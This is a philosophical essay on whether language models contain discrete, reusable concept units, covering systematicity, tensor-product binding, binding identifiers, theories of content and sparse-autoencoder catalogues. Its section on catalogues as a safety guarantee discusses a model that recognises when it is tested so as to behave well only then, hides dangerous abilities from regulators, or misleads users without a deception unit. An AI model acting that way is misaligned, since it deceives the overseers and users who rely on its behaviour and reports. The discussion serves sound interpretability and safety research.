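Concepts could still be represented by a discrete list of subspaces or manifolds, each of which can be present or absent in a given activation vector. But the evidence indicates that at least days, months and character counts are not represented by units that vary only in intensity. Nobody knows how common such cases are in language models. Engels and colleagues found few interpretable cases beyond the circles they reported, and couldn't tell whether others were absent or they had missed them with their method. A concept like "text in Arabic" may well have a single direction.

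Individual days could still be discrete as ranges on a continuous scale, like "cold" and "warm" on a thermometer. If Mistral determines the day from the angle, each day corresponds to a convex, wedge-shaped region of their shared plane, of the kind Gärdenfors describes. The boundaries between wedges would depend on how later layers respond, and they may be soft. When Bhalla and colleagues moved Llama's activation vectors gradually from Wednesday to Thursday, the probabilities of the model's possible answers changed smoothly. A sharp switch appears only when the model has to output a single word.

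## How concept units could combine into thoughts

"The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" involve the same three concepts, so a network that recorded only which concept units were active could not distinguish them. If units recur as parts of different thoughts, as the claim of recombination requires, the network also needs a way to combine them.

### The argument from systematic thought

In 1988, Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that minds must have such a way of combining parts. Their argument has three steps:

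1. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John.
2. The best explanation is that the two thoughts have the same parts (John, Mary and loving) in different arrangements.
3. So minds have reusable parts and a structure in which to arrange them.

They call the ability in the first step systematicity. The language of thought is the system of structured mental representations that would explain it. Fodor also held that most concepts have no parts, but this argument doesn't depend on that.

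An unsystematic mind would be like a tourist who has memorised a phrase book. The tourist might know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat, but not that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers don't have gaps like this, and Fodor and Pylyshyn expect that animals don't have them in their thinking either. It would be strange if an animal could learn to choose the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle, but could never learn to choose the one in which the triangle is larger than the square.

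They were criticizing connectionism, the view that the mind is a network of simple connected units. Such a network could have a unit for "John loves Mary" without having one for "Mary loves John". In their view, splitting the thought into units such as "John as lover" and "Mary as loved" doesn't help, because "John as lover" and "John as loved" have only their labels in common, so a network could still have one without the other.

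They also point out that such units become ambiguous when the network has to represent two facts at once. "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" would activate units for John and Bill as agents, for Mary and Sally as the objects of their feelings, and for loving and hating. "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary" would activate the same six units. More specific units, such as "John as someone who loves Mary", would remove the ambiguity, but the network would need an enormous number of them. With 1,000 people and 100 relations, there are only 1,100 concepts but 100 million possible facts about who stands in which relation to whom.

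Each step of the argument has critics. The first step is an empirical claim, and Fodor and Pylyshyn admit that nobody knows exactly how systematic language is. Idioms are an exception, since someone can know the words "kicked" and "bucket" without knowing that "kicked the bucket" means "died". *Systematicity*, a study that compared people with neural networks, reports strong psychological evidence that people generalise as the argument requires. However, we can't assume the first step is true of a language model without testing it.

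A critic of the second step could say that a network is systematic because it learned from text in which the same names appear in both roles. Fodor and Pylyshyn would answer that this makes systematicity an accident of training, whereas a classical system, which operates on structured symbols, is systematic by design. But their explanation assumes that "John" and "the girl" belong to the same grammatical category, so that either can go on either side of "loves". A classical system with separate categories for subjects and objects would still be unsystematic. Fodor and Pylyshyn cite evidence that children never treat subjects and objects as separate categories, but this doesn't follow from children having a language of thought.

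The usual reply to this conclusion is that a network can have reusable parts too. Fodor and Pylyshyn agree that one could build a classical system out of a network, but they say the network would then be only the machinery on which the language of thought runs. McLaughlin (2009), in *Systematicity redux*, describes this as a dilemma for connectionists. If they can't explain systematicity, their theory is inadequate, and if they explain it by building a language of thought, their theory is not an alternative to the classical one. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) lists several networks meant to escape the dilemma and concludes that it was generally unclear whether they did.

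The dilemma matters less for recombination, because a network that implements a language of thought has reusable parts. A network might also only approximate a classical system, combining concepts reliably in simple or common cases and less reliably in others.

### Binding with tensor products

Suppose a layer has perpendicular directions for "red", "blue", "square" and "circle", and adds up the ones that apply. A picture of a red square and a blue circle gives

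red + square + blue + circle

and a picture of a blue square and a red circle gives the same sum. If the four directions are the axes, both pictures have the activation vector (1, 1, 1, 1). This is the binding problem. No probe could tell the pictures apart, however sophisticated it was, because the two vectors are identical.

*Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) surveys the solutions researchers have proposed since the early days of neural networks. In 1990, Paul Smolensky proposed multiplying the vectors that belong together, then adding the products. The tensor product of two vectors, written ⊗, is a table of every entry of the first multiplied by every entry of the second. Let red be (1, 0), blue (0, 1), square (0.6, 0.8) and circle (0.8, −0.6).

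| | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| red ⊗ square | 0.6, 0.8 | 0, 0 |
| blue ⊗ circle | 0, 0 | 0.8, −0.6 |
| Red square and blue circle (sum of the two above) | 0.6, 0.8 | 0.8, −0.6 |
| Blue square and red circle | 0.8, −0.6 | 0.6, 0.8 |

The two pictures now have different representations. To find the colour of the square, the network takes the dot product of each row with the vector for "square". In the first picture this gives 0.36 + 0.64 = 1 for the first row and 0.48 − 0.48 = 0 for the second. The answer is (1, 0), which is red. In the second picture the same calculation gives (0, 1), which is blue.

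The same numbers can represent thoughts about people. If we replace red with John, blue with Mary, square with "lover" and circle with "loved", the first picture becomes "John loves Mary" and the second becomes "Mary loves John". Any person can fill either role, because the multiplication works the same way for every pair of vectors. In simulations in *Systematicity*, two common types of network generalised less well than people, but networks that used tensor products did not have this limitation.

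Binding two vectors of 4,000 entries each with a tensor product produces a table of 16 million entries. Wattenberg and Viégas describe ways to compress the table back to 4,000 entries, but the network can then recover the original vectors only approximately. Recovery is also inexact if the directions overlap. If "square" and "circle" had a dot product of 0.5, asking for the colour of the square in a scene with a red square and a blue circle would return red plus half of blue.

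Binding people to roles doesn't fully solve the problem of representing two facts at once. "John loves Mary and Bill loves Sally" has the same sum as "John loves Sally and Bill loves Mary", because in both, John and Bill are the lovers and Mary and Sally are the ones loved. The network would also have to bind each person and role to a label for the fact, such as "first" or "second".

It is unclear whether trained networks use tensor products. Wattenberg and Viégas cite one study with largely negative results for CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and another that found some signs of tensor products in recurrent networks, an older type of language model.

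### Whether the parts have to be causes

When an ordinary computer program uses the symbol "John", it reads the symbol from memory. A tensor product contains only a table of numbers, each of which may combine contributions from several bindings. Smolensky argued that parts such as "John" and "lover" help to explain why a network is systematic but need not be causally active as symbols are, since only the numbers in the table would be causally active.

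In a 1990 article, Fodor and Brian McLaughlin replied that this gives up the explanation. In a classical system, the symbol for "John" is physically present whenever the thought that John loves Mary is present. In a tensor product, only the total is present, just as the sum 7 doesn't contain the 3 and the 4 that were added to get it. Parts that aren't present can't cause anything, so they can't explain why someone who can think one thought can also think the other.

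Fodor is right that the total can be divided in more than one way, but the rest of the network may use one division in particular. If a later layer takes the dot product of the total with "lover", the result depends on who is bound to that role, and only on that if the roles are perpendicular. Replacing John with Mary in that role would change the result predictably. In the same way, we say that the sideways component of a wind pushes a boat off course, although the air moves in only one direction. A researcher can therefore test whether a part matters by changing it and observing the effect on the network.

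### Binding identifiers in language models

A language model has an advantage over the layer with the coloured shapes because it computes a separate activation vector for each token. *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) studied how models use these vectors to keep track of pairs. In the main task, a model read, for example, that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, and then had to name the city where one of them lives.

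They proposed that the model adds a binding identifier, a vector that means roughly "first pair" or "second pair", to the vectors for the things that belong together:

- Alice + first identifier for people, France + first identifier for countries
- Bob + second identifier for people, Thailand + second identifier for countries

To answer a question about Bob, the model looks for the country whose identifier matches his. Addition is enough here because the four vectors stay at separate tokens. Adding them all together would erase the pairings again.

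To test the proposal, they estimated the difference between the two identifiers by averaging over 500 samples. They then added this difference to the vector for the first country and subtracted it from the vector for the second, which should swap the identifiers without changing the countries. If the proposal is right, the model should then answer as if Alice lived in Bangkok and Bob in Paris.

In LLaMA 30B, an early model from Meta, accuracy relative to the original text fell from at least 99 per cent to at most 3 per cent. Swapping the people's identifiers instead had the same effect. Swapping both restored the original pairs, and accuracy returned to at least 97 per cent. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

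Identifiers estimated from one kind of text also worked in others. In texts about three people and three countries, the model was right 88 per cent of the time with identifiers from similar texts, 80 per cent with identifiers from a task about fruits and 71 per cent with identifiers from a task about coloured shapes. Guessing would be right 33 per cent of the time. But Feng and Steinhardt found one question-answering task in which the model bound things differently, so the mechanism isn't universal.

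These results are good evidence for recombination, because they suggest that the model represents France with the same vector regardless of who lives there and adds the identifier separately. They also show that a vector can have a large causal role in a thought without representing a concept in the ordinary sense, since an identifier only marks which things belong together. Wattenberg and Viégas warn that SAEs and probes may miss such vectors, because identifiers can be arbitrary as long as they differ from one another within a text.

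### Longer lists

Two or three pairs are an easy test. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) used lists of up to 20 groups to study what information a model uses to find the answer once it has read the question. They tested nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

In one example, the model reads that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and has to say what Tim loves. The researchers replace its activation vector at the last token with one from a different text, in which Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. The model's new answer depends on the information in the transferred vector.

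| Information in the transferred vector | Answer in the original text |
|---|---|
| The position of the answer (second pair) | Jam |
| The name in the question (Ann) | Ale |
| A pointer to the answer itself (pie) | Pie |

The models used all three. Gemma 2 2B relied mainly on position for the first and last groups in a list of 20, but position accounted for only about 20 per cent of its answers in the middle. Many of its other answers came from neighbouring groups, which suggests that position gave only a rough location. The name and the pointer were more precise. Which mattered more depended on whether the question was about the first or last item in a group, because a language model can pass information forward through a text but not back.

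To test whether the vector held a pointer to the answer or the answer itself, the researchers transferred a vector from a text in which the answer was "cod" into the original text, which did not contain that word. The model did not answer "cod", but it did when they transferred the vector from one layer later. The earlier vector must therefore have contained a pointer, which was useless in a text without the word.

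Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the three kinds of information in a simple formula to predict how likely Gemma was to give each possible answer. On a scale from 0 to 1, the similarity between the predicted and actual probabilities averaged 0.95. A formula that used only position scored 0.44, below the 0.50 from treating all answers as equally likely.

A classical program that stored a list of pairs would retrieve the tenth as easily as the first, so these models only approximate such a program. A defender of the language of thought could reply that people also remember the beginning and end of a list best. Fodor and Pylyshyn distinguish what a person knows from the limits of memory and attention, and the same distinction might apply to models. But nobody has separately identified the perfect knowledge that such limits would obscure in a model.

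Neither set of experiments directly tests the example that began the argument. In both, people always fill one role and countries or pies always fill the other, as when a person lives in a country or loves a pie. The results show that models can reuse a concept with different partners, but not that a model uses the same unit for John when he loves and when he is loved. A better test would use lists such as "Ann admires Tim, Tim admires Joe", transfer the vector for Tim from one role to the other, and check whether the model's answers change as predicted.

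### How binding can create extra atoms

Even if a network reuses its concepts, an SAE may make it look as though it doesn't. Wattenberg and Viégas explain this with another method of binding, in which the network leaves the first vector alone and multiplies the second by a fixed matrix A:

r = x + Ay

Suppose "dog" is (1, 0, 0, 0), "man" is (0, 1, 0, 0), and A moves the first two entries to the last two places. If x is the biter and y is the victim, "the dog bit the man" is (1, 0, 0, 1) and "the man bit the dog" is (0, 1, 1, 0). An SAE trained on many such vectors would probably learn four atoms, two for "dog" and two for "man". Wattenberg and Viégas call the duplicates echoes. A researcher might mistake these echoes for new concepts, such as "animal that bites" and "animal that someone bites".

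A network with 1,000 concepts and two roles could produce 2,000 atoms in this way. With tensor products the number could reach a million, one for every pair of concepts, just as the coloured shapes could have an atom for every combination. Some pairs, such as "inspiring architecture", might be too rare in the training data for the SAE to learn. Wattenberg and Viégas point to a possible example of atoms for combinations in Anthropic's SAE from 2023. It had one atom for prepositions in scientific text and another for prepositions in discussions of poetry, but none for prepositions in general.

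Echoes could also explain why a direction that is good for reading a concept is sometimes bad for changing it. Suppose a layer adds information about the previous word to each token's vector. The vectors would then have one direction for "this word is toxic" and another for "the previous word was toxic". A probe might learn the second direction, while the model relied mostly on the first to choose its next word. Removing the probe's direction would do little to make the output less toxic.

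The two "dog" atoms are much like the units "John as lover" and "John as loved" that Fodor and Pylyshyn rejected. They objected that nothing connects such units, but here the matrix A does. It turns "dog as biter" into "dog as victim" and "man as biter" into "man as victim", so a network that acquired a new concept could use it in both roles immediately. A list of atoms doesn't show whether a network has such a matrix. Wattenberg and Viégas suggest looking for a single linear transformation that pairs up many apparently redundant atoms. They present echoes as a conjecture, and finding such a transformation would be strong evidence for it.

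### Whether a language of thought needs digital symbols

The classical theory requires reusable parts, and Piccinini (2025) argues in *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought* that it also requires digital symbols. These are strings of discrete states, each belonging to one of a finite number of types, like the letters in a line of text. The system must reliably tell the types apart, and the states must have a definite order. Piccinini concludes that if brains have no such symbols, the classical theory is false of them.

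Piccinini argues that they have none, because neural representations are typically graded. The fact that people think in categories doesn't show otherwise. Walking, jogging and running are distinct ways of moving, for example, but the neural activity that distinguishes them can vary by degrees. He doesn't reject the language of thought altogether. He thinks some neural representations have parts that work like subjects and predicates and combine into something like sentences, but that the brain encodes and processes them in a non-digital way.

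Fodor and Pylyshyn had already given the main classical reply in 1988, when they argued that a theory of the mind is about representations and that a classical system could run on a network whose individual elements represent nothing. In an ordinary computer, for example, voltages vary continuously, but the circuits treat them as 0 or 1. Graded activity in neurons therefore doesn't rule out digital symbols at a higher level. According to Piccinini, Fodor agreed in 2005 that neural processes appear not to be digital, but concluded only that they aren't computations.

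Piccinini answers that the hardware matters because it determines which operations a system can carry out and therefore which kinds of symbols it can use. The classical reply does show that a brain with graded neurons could use digital symbols, but to show that it actually uses them, a defender would have to identify states that the brain reliably treats as one symbol or another, as an engineer can do for a computer.

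Piccinini's argument is about brains, but his definition of digital symbols can also be applied to the binding identifiers in language models. When Feng and Steinhardt moved one identifier gradually towards another, the model confused the pairs more often, and its accuracy fell to about 50 per cent, no better than guessing between two answers. Mixtures of identifiers often worked as well as the originals, provided they were far enough apart. Identifiers therefore vary by degrees and don't belong to a fixed set of types, so they aren't digital symbols by his definition, even though the model uses them to track who lives where.

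## Whether having a concept requires a unit with a fixed meaning

A binding identifier may mark Alice in one text and a red square in the next. Its meaning changes from text to text if it means whatever it currently marks, but stays the same if it means "first pair", just as the word "I" follows one rule although it refers to a different person for each speaker. We therefore can't test whether a unit means the same thing in every context without some account of what gives a unit its meaning.

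### What fixes a unit's content

Philosophers call such an account a theory of content. Williams and colleagues mention several things that could determine what a vector in a network represents, including the inputs that produce it, its effects on behaviour and its relations to other vehicles. These can imply different contents for the same SAE atom. Suppose researchers find the following about an atom they have labelled "text in Arabic".

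| What fixes the content | What the researchers find | Content on this account |
|---|---|---|
| Its causes | The atom is most active on Arabic text | Text in Arabic |
| Its later use | Later layers use it only to choose the Arabic comma and question mark | Text that takes these marks |
| Its relations to other units | Its direction is close to those of the atoms for Hebrew and Persian | Text that runs from right to left |

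All three descriptions fit an Arabic newspaper. Suppose a Persian newspaper also activates the atom. The network has then misclassified Persian as Arabic under the first description, but it has made no error under the other two, since Persian is written from right to left and uses the same comma and question mark as Arabic.

In the simplest causal account, a state represents whatever it carries information about. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, call this the least restrictive notion of representation. It is common in machine learning, but it implies that a person's heart rate represents their excitement. It also often fails to determine what a state represents. For example, some neurons in the visual cortex respond to a bright patch next to a dark one. Such a neuron carries information about an edge in the image, the boundary between two objects and the texture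 of a surface, and the account gives no basis for choosing among them.

The account also implies that a representation can never be wrong. Someone who puts on glasses that flip the image may reach to the left for an object on the right. Their visual system seems to misrepresent where the object is, even though its states carry as much information about the object's position as anyone else's. Similarly, an atom that is active for Arabic and Persian carries information about "Arabic or Persian", so on this account its activation for Persian could never count as an error.

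Stricter accounts require that the system could use the information, or that it does use it. The signals leaving the retina contain information about which object a person is looking at, but the brain has to process them further before a linear probe could read it. A successful linear probe therefore suggests that information is in a usable form. An intervention can show that the network uses the information, but may not show what the information represents. One popular method repeatedly trains a probe and erases the direction it finds. Harding (2023), cited by Williams and colleagues, argues that this method can't distinguish the proposed content from other content that accompanies it. For example, if nearly all the right-to-left text in an experiment is Arabic, erasing "Arabic" will also erase "right-to-left", and any change in the output will fit both labels.

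### Labels and the strongest activations

Labels based on an atom's top passages rely entirely on its causes, and only on the strongest of them.

In his 2024 essay, Smith described a case where this seemed to give the wrong answer. A language model has to keep track of "dogs" being plural to continue "The dogs that chased the cat" with "are" rather than "is". Smith used SAEs to study how small Pythia models handle such sentences, and several atoms seemed to represent whether the noun was singular or plural. But when he looked at the passages from the whole dataset that activated these atoms most, many of the atoms appeared to have a more specific role. Smith argued that this doesn't give them a more specific meaning in the calculation he was studying.

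A label based on the passages where an atom is most active can be too narrow. Suppose an atom is active on 10,000 plural nouns, at intensity 10 on the 1,000 that name animals and at intensity 2 on the rest. The 20 passages with the highest intensity would all mention animals, so the atom would be labeled "plural animals". But if the next layer selects "are" whenever the intensity is above 1, the atom marks any plural noun, and the label fits only a tenth of its uses.

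This atom would still have a constant meaning if every later layer used it in the same way. Smith, adapting Wittgenstein, also argues that an atom's meaning is its use in the network, and we have no particular reason to expect that use to be the same everywhere. Another part of the network might respond only to intensities above 5 and use them to predict words about animals. The same atom would then mean "plural" in one calculation and "plural animal" in another, even within a single sentence.

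An atom can also have two meanings if we judge by what activates it, but only one if we judge by how later layers use it. For example, an atom might be active for coffee in recipes and coffins in obituaries, while later layers use it only to complete words that begin with "coff".

Smith made his observation in passing and gave no figures, so it is evidence that labels can mislead, but not of how often an atom's meaning changes with context. A direct test would be to change the same atom in relative clauses, lists and computer code, and compare the effects.

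### Meaning as a position among other meanings

Philosophers have argued since the late 1980s about the third account, on which a unit's content depends on its relations to other units. In 1989 Paul Churchland argued that the distances between a network's activation vectors capture similarity of meaning. On this view, a vector means "dog" partly because it lies close to the vector for "wolf" and far from the vector for "lightbulb". Laakso and Cottrell, in *How Can I Know What You Think?* (1998), see much in the view's favour because it would explain why people largely agree about which things are similar, why they recognise a word faster just after seeing a related one, and why some members of a category seem more typical than others.

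In 1992, Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore attacked Churchland's view, which they called state-space semantics. They argued that it leads to holism, the doctrine that the content of each of a person's thoughts depends on the content of all the others. What someone means by "that's a dog" would then depend on what they mean by "that's a lightbulb". Fodor and Lepore thought that holism would make communication, language learning and scientific progress impossible, since people who disagreed about anything would never have exactly the same thought.

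Churchland could reply that two people need only have similar concepts, in similar positions. But Fodor and Lepore pointed out that positions can be compared only within the same space, and two people share a space only if its dimensions stand for the same properties for both. To tell whether two dimensions stand for the same property, we would already have to know when two things have the same meaning, which the theory was supposed to explain. The problem looks even worse for networks, because one network may have four neurons in a layer while another has nine.

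Laakso and Cottrell accept that relations determine meaning but deny that comparing two networks requires matching their dimensions. They propose giving both networks the same inputs and measuring the distances between activation vectors within each network. For m inputs, each network has m(m − 1)/2 distances, one for every pair of inputs. The correlation between the two lists of distances measures how similar the networks' representations are.

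For example, suppose one network represents red, purple and blue in two dimensions as (0, 0), (3, 0) and (3, 4), and another represents them in three dimensions as (1, 1, 1), (1, 1, 7) and (1, 9, 7). Their distances are:

| Pair | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Red and purple | 3 | 6 |
| Purple and blue | 4 | 8 |
| Red and blue | 5 | 10 |

The correlation is exactly 1, although the networks have different numbers of dimensions and none of their coordinates match. Moving, rotating, reflecting or uniformly enlarging either set of points would not change the result.

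To test this, they trained small networks to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. Each sample was a list of light measurements at 12 wavelengths, and they presented these lists in four ways, as if to four species with different eyes. One version used the 12 numbers themselves, one spread each number over five neurons, and one wrote each number in binary. The fourth replaced the measurements with a sample number from 1 to 627, which still contained some information about colour because the samples were in order of colour. For each version, they trained five networks from different random weights, each with three neurons in the middle layer.

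Correlations between networks with the same version of the input were always above 0.87. Those between networks with different versions were above 0.8, except when they involved the numbered samples, where they were somewhat lower. Some of this agreement was already in the inputs, since the first two versions had almost the same distances. The binary version is more informative, because before training its distances had a correlation of only about 0.6 with those of the other two. In further experiments, networks with different numbers of neurons in the middle layer also developed similar representations.

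This answers the narrower objection by showing that researchers can compare two spaces without knowing what their dimensions mean. But all the networks learned the same five labels, and any networks that put samples of the same colour close together and samples of different colours far apart will have roughly similar distances between samples. Networks that had learned different tasks might not agree so well.

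The method relies on causes as well as relations. Distances of 3, 4 and 5 between three points could equally well describe three towns on a map. Laakso and Cottrell know that the points stand for colours because they know which colour sample produced each one.

Neuroscientists later adopted a similar method. In *Representational Similarity Analysis*, Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008) faced a practical version of Fodor and Lepore's problem, since there is no obvious way to match the neurons of a computer model with the measurements from a brain scan. Researchers now use many such measures but, according to The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics*, still don't agree on what it means for two neural systems to be alike. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues warn that comparing distances can mislead researchers about mechanism. For example, two networks could place the same pictures at similar distances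 from one another even if one used the shapes of objects and the other used textures that happened to go with those shapes.

Holism is less of a threat to constant meaning within a single network. The network's weights don't change from one input to the next, so the relations between its units can stay the same. Holism causes problems when researchers apply a label from one network to another, or keep using it after further training. They can then expect only that the meaning is similar, and the degree of similarity will depend on the measure they choose.

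### Knowledge without a unit

Even if every unit had a fixed meaning, a network might have concepts that no unit represents. Smith noticed that researchers tend to overlook this possibility. Anthropic's researchers suggested that a model might have orders of magnitude more features than the 34 million atoms in their largest SAE. According to Smith, one reason to think so is that models can state facts for which nobody has found an atom. But this doesn't show that atoms are missing unless a network must have an atom for everything it knows.

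Smith's alternative comes from Daniel Dennett's essay *Styles of Mental Representation*, which argues against the assumption that computation requires representation. A system represents something explicitly if some part of it stands for that thing, as a cell in a spreadsheet stands for a price. It represents something tacitly if no part stands for that thing and the knowledge lies in how the system is disposed to behave.

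A network that adds two numbers by giving them equal weights gives the same answer for 3 + 5 as for 5 + 3. Its outputs follow the rule that order doesn't matter, but none of its activations represents that rule.

A chess program can reliably avoid leaving its queen undefended without having anything that stands for "undefended queen". Suppose it is choosing between two moves, and its opponent has two possible replies to each. After move A, the replies lead to positions that the program scores at 0.6 and 0.5. After move B, they lead to positions scored at 0.9 and 0.1, where the 0.1 reflects the loss of the queen. The program scores each move by the opponent's best reply, so A gets 0.5 and B gets 0.1, and it plays A. A human player would say that B leaves the queen undefended, but the program chose A by comparing the scores of positions.

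Smith makes the same point about AlphaZero, which combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. If AlphaZero chooses one move over another because a search 200 moves deep gave a better result, the reasons for that choice may not be represented in any part smaller than the whole system. He accepts that some facts about a position can be read from AlphaZero's network, and that the decision itself must be explicit at some point.

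Someone who thinks concepts are mental representations could reply that the chess program lacks the concept "undefended queen". Completeness would then still hold, since it applies only to the concepts a network has. If concepts are abilities, the program may well have this one, in which case completeness fails. Which view is right makes little difference to predicting what the program will do, because it protects its queen either way.

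These examples show that tacit knowledge is possible, but not how much of it language models have. Smith would be surprised to find a literal search of this kind inside a language model's weights. Researchers can also easily mistake a unit they haven't found for tacit knowledge. For example, Claude's tracking of line length looks tacit when examined with the Jacobian lens, but an older Claude model represents character counts along a curve, which suggests that the tracking may not be tacit.

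### The regress argument

Dennett's argument for tacit representation starts from a problem with explanations that use only explicit representations. Suppose we explain how someone chooses a legal chess move by saying that they picture the board in their mind. They probably do, but we still have to explain how they choose a legal move on that imagined board. Adding an explicit rule about how knights move doesn't solve the problem, because we would then have to explain how they apply the rule. If each explanation requires another representation, the series never ends, so at some point the system must do the right thing without consulting anything.

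Smith applies this to concept units. If a network understands Arabic by activating an "Arabic" unit, we still have to explain how the unit understands Arabic. He allows that we learn something important about the format in which the network holds the information by finding the unit, but not how the network recognises Arabic. A unit that responds to any letter of the Arabic alphabet is very different from one that is sensitive to grammar, and much easier to explain. In a later review of his essay, Smith called the regress probably "always fatal" to any version of the strong hypothesis that includes monosemanticity.

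That is too strong if, as many researchers assume, the unit is only an intermediate variable. In Claude's answer about the animal that spins webs, for example, the representation of "spider" does not need to understand spiders. Earlier layers compute it and later layers use it, and each step consists of weighted sums and other simple operations that require no understanding, so the regress stops there. Smith is more sympathetic to a view of this kind, on which a network mostly works with atoms that need not mean anything to people, though he remains sceptical of it.

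The regress refutes the claim that a network has a unit for everything it knows. A network also has to know how to use its units, and that knowledge must be tacit at some level. But the regress doesn't establish which knowledge is tacit. A network could have a unit for "knight" and only tacit knowledge of how knights move. Completeness could therefore still be true of concepts, even though it is false of knowledge in general.

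### A network without separate beliefs

A network could also store knowledge in its weights without any particular weights belonging to any particular fact. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) argued in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* that if human memory works like this, there are no such things as beliefs.

Ramsey and colleagues start their argument from the ordinary assumption that beliefs have a property they call functional discreteness. A person can gain or lose functionally discrete beliefs one at a time, and one such belief can contribute to an inference while another plays no part. For example, Henry may wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. If Inspector Clouseau concludes that the butler is lying, there is a fact about which belief led him to that conclusion, his belief that the village hotel is closed or his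 belief that the morning train is out of service.

Older models of memory store each proposition separately. A semantic network, for example, is a diagram with a node for each proposition, so deleting the node for "cats have paws" leaves the others intact.

Ramsey and colleagues trained a network with 16 input neurons, four hidden neurons and one output neuron to classify 16 propositions as true or false. Ten were true, such as "Dogs have fur", and six were false, such as "Fish have legs". After training, the output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one. The network also correctly classified "Cats have legs" as true and "Cats have scales" as false, although neither proposition was in its training data.

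They then trained a second network on the same propositions plus "Fish have eggs". The two networks differed in many places, and no single difference corresponded to the added proposition. The researchers concluded that the networks had no separate part for any proposition, so it made no sense to ask whether the representation of "Dogs have fur" had a role in a given answer.

Some of this overlap comes from the design. Each proposition was a pattern of 16 ones and zeros. "Dogs have fur" and "Dogs have paws" each turned on eight input neurons, six of them shared, so three-quarters of the input connections active for one were also active for the other. With this much overlap and only four hidden neurons, the network could hardly have stored the facts separately. Ramsey and colleagues describe their networks as tiny toys and defend only the conditional claim that if human memory works this way,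 beliefs as people ordinarily conceive of them don't exist. They expected that critics of connectionism such as Fodor and Pylyshyn might welcome the claim, since anyone sure that beliefs exist can use it to argue that human memory doesn't work this way.

One objection is that the network does have a discrete state for each proposition, which is the pattern of activity in its four hidden neurons. The reply is that this pattern exists only while the network is processing the proposition, whereas people believe for years that kangaroos are marsupials, mostly without thinking about it. This also matters for SAEs, which find atoms in activation vectors. A complete list of atoms would describe what a network represents while it processes an input, but it might leave out much of what is stored in the network's weights.

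Ramsey and colleagues concede that the networks might have a hidden code with a separate part for each proposition. Discovering one would seriously undermine their argument, but they think it is up to critics to show that such a code is likely.

In *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, Egan (1995) argues that a belief can be functionally discrete even if the machinery behind it is not. Her example is the gene for sickle-cell anaemia, which has a distinct role in causing the disease, although the chemical structures that make it up may have no distinct role in the laws of biochemistry. She also describes a simple network, by Forster and Saidel, in which a single representation could be added or deleted even though it was distributed over the network.

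Egan is right that knowledge spread over many weights can still be discrete in its effects. Her reply successfully defends the existence of beliefs, but it is less useful to someone who hopes to find them by taking a network apart, because a discrete belief need not correspond to any distinct part of it. A researcher would have to try removing one fact and check whether the others remain. Even this test needs some care because, as Egan points out, someone who forgets that he has unplugged the phone also forgets that he has unplugged something, so losing one belief always means losing others.

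### Catalogues of units as a safety guarantee

Plans to rule out harmful mechanisms by listing all of a model's features depend on completeness. Suppose researchers want to know whether a model has the concept of being tested, which it could use to behave well only during tests. If they find a unit for this concept, and changing the unit changes the model's behaviour as they predicted, they have good evidence that the model has the concept. But if they find no such unit, they can conclude that the model lacks it only if completeness holds and their catalogue includes every unit.

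If an incomplete catalogue has no unit for a concept, that is still some evidence that the model lacks the concept. Suppose researchers initially think there is a 20 per cent chance that the model has it. If the catalogue would include a unit for the concept in 90 per cent of the cases where the model has it, finding none lowers the chance to about 2 per cent. If the catalogue would include one in only half of those cases, finding none lowers it only to about 11 per cent. Researchers can estimate this rate from concepts that the model clearly shows in its behaviour, but the estimate may not apply to a concept that it shows only when nobody is testing it.

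Even a complete catalogue of units wouldn't be enough to find every dangerous concept if a unit's meaning could change with how strongly it activates. If the passages that activate a unit most strongly were all about school exams, the unit would get a harmless label, even if the model also used weaker activations of it to recognise that someone was testing the model. The catalogue would then list the dangerous concept under the harmless label.

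Tacit goals are a further problem. Smith points out that many animals behave as if they were trying to leave as many descendants as possible, through many separate behaviours, although nothing inside them represents that goal. A language model might similarly mislead people through many separate habits, without a unit for deception. Whether this would count as deception depends on the definition. Williams and colleagues explain that, on the standard view in philosophy, deceiving someone requires intending to make them believe something false, whereas under looser definitions any system that persistently misleads its users is deceptive. Even if a catalogue of the model's units could rule out an intention to deceive, it might not rule out the misleading behaviour.

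Finding a unit also doesn't show that the model will use it to do harm. A model needs some concept of deception to summarise a detective novel. Williams and colleagues imagine three mechanisms that withhold information. One hides dangerous abilities from regulators, another protects the home addresses of public figures, and the third declines to diagnose chest pain and sends the user to emergency care. Only the first should be removed, but a label like "withholds information" would fit all three.

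Smith has become more confident in his criticism since 2024. In his later review, he wrote that "the strong feature hypothesis is wrong" would have been a better title than "could be wrong". He still thinks SAEs are useful for exploring and debugging a model, as long as nobody mistakes their atoms for the model's true variables. Even if he is overconfident, a guarantee that depends on a catalogue being complete is unreliable if there is serious doubt that it is.

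## Whether the units are discovered or imposed by the method

The last of the seven claims, independence of method, is that the units exist whether or not anyone uses a particular tool to find them. If a tool could produce an equally convincing catalogue of units for any network, its catalogue would be little evidence that a given network contains those units.

A division between concepts can come from a network's training or from the researcher's tool, and only a division that comes from the tool counts against the claim that the units are discovered. A network trained on English text may separate "blue" from "green", although the spectrum has no gap between them. That division comes from the training data, but a researcher who found it would still have discovered something about the network.

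### Three views of what a unit is

Realists think the units exist in the network whether or not a method finds them. Their best argument is that intervening on a unit changes the model's output in the expected way. When researchers replaced "spider" with "ant" in Claude's activation vector, the answer changed from eight legs to six, which would be a strange coincidence if nothing in the model corresponded to either animal. The philosopher Ian Hacking argued similarly that physicists should believe in electrons because they can spray them at things to produce other effects.

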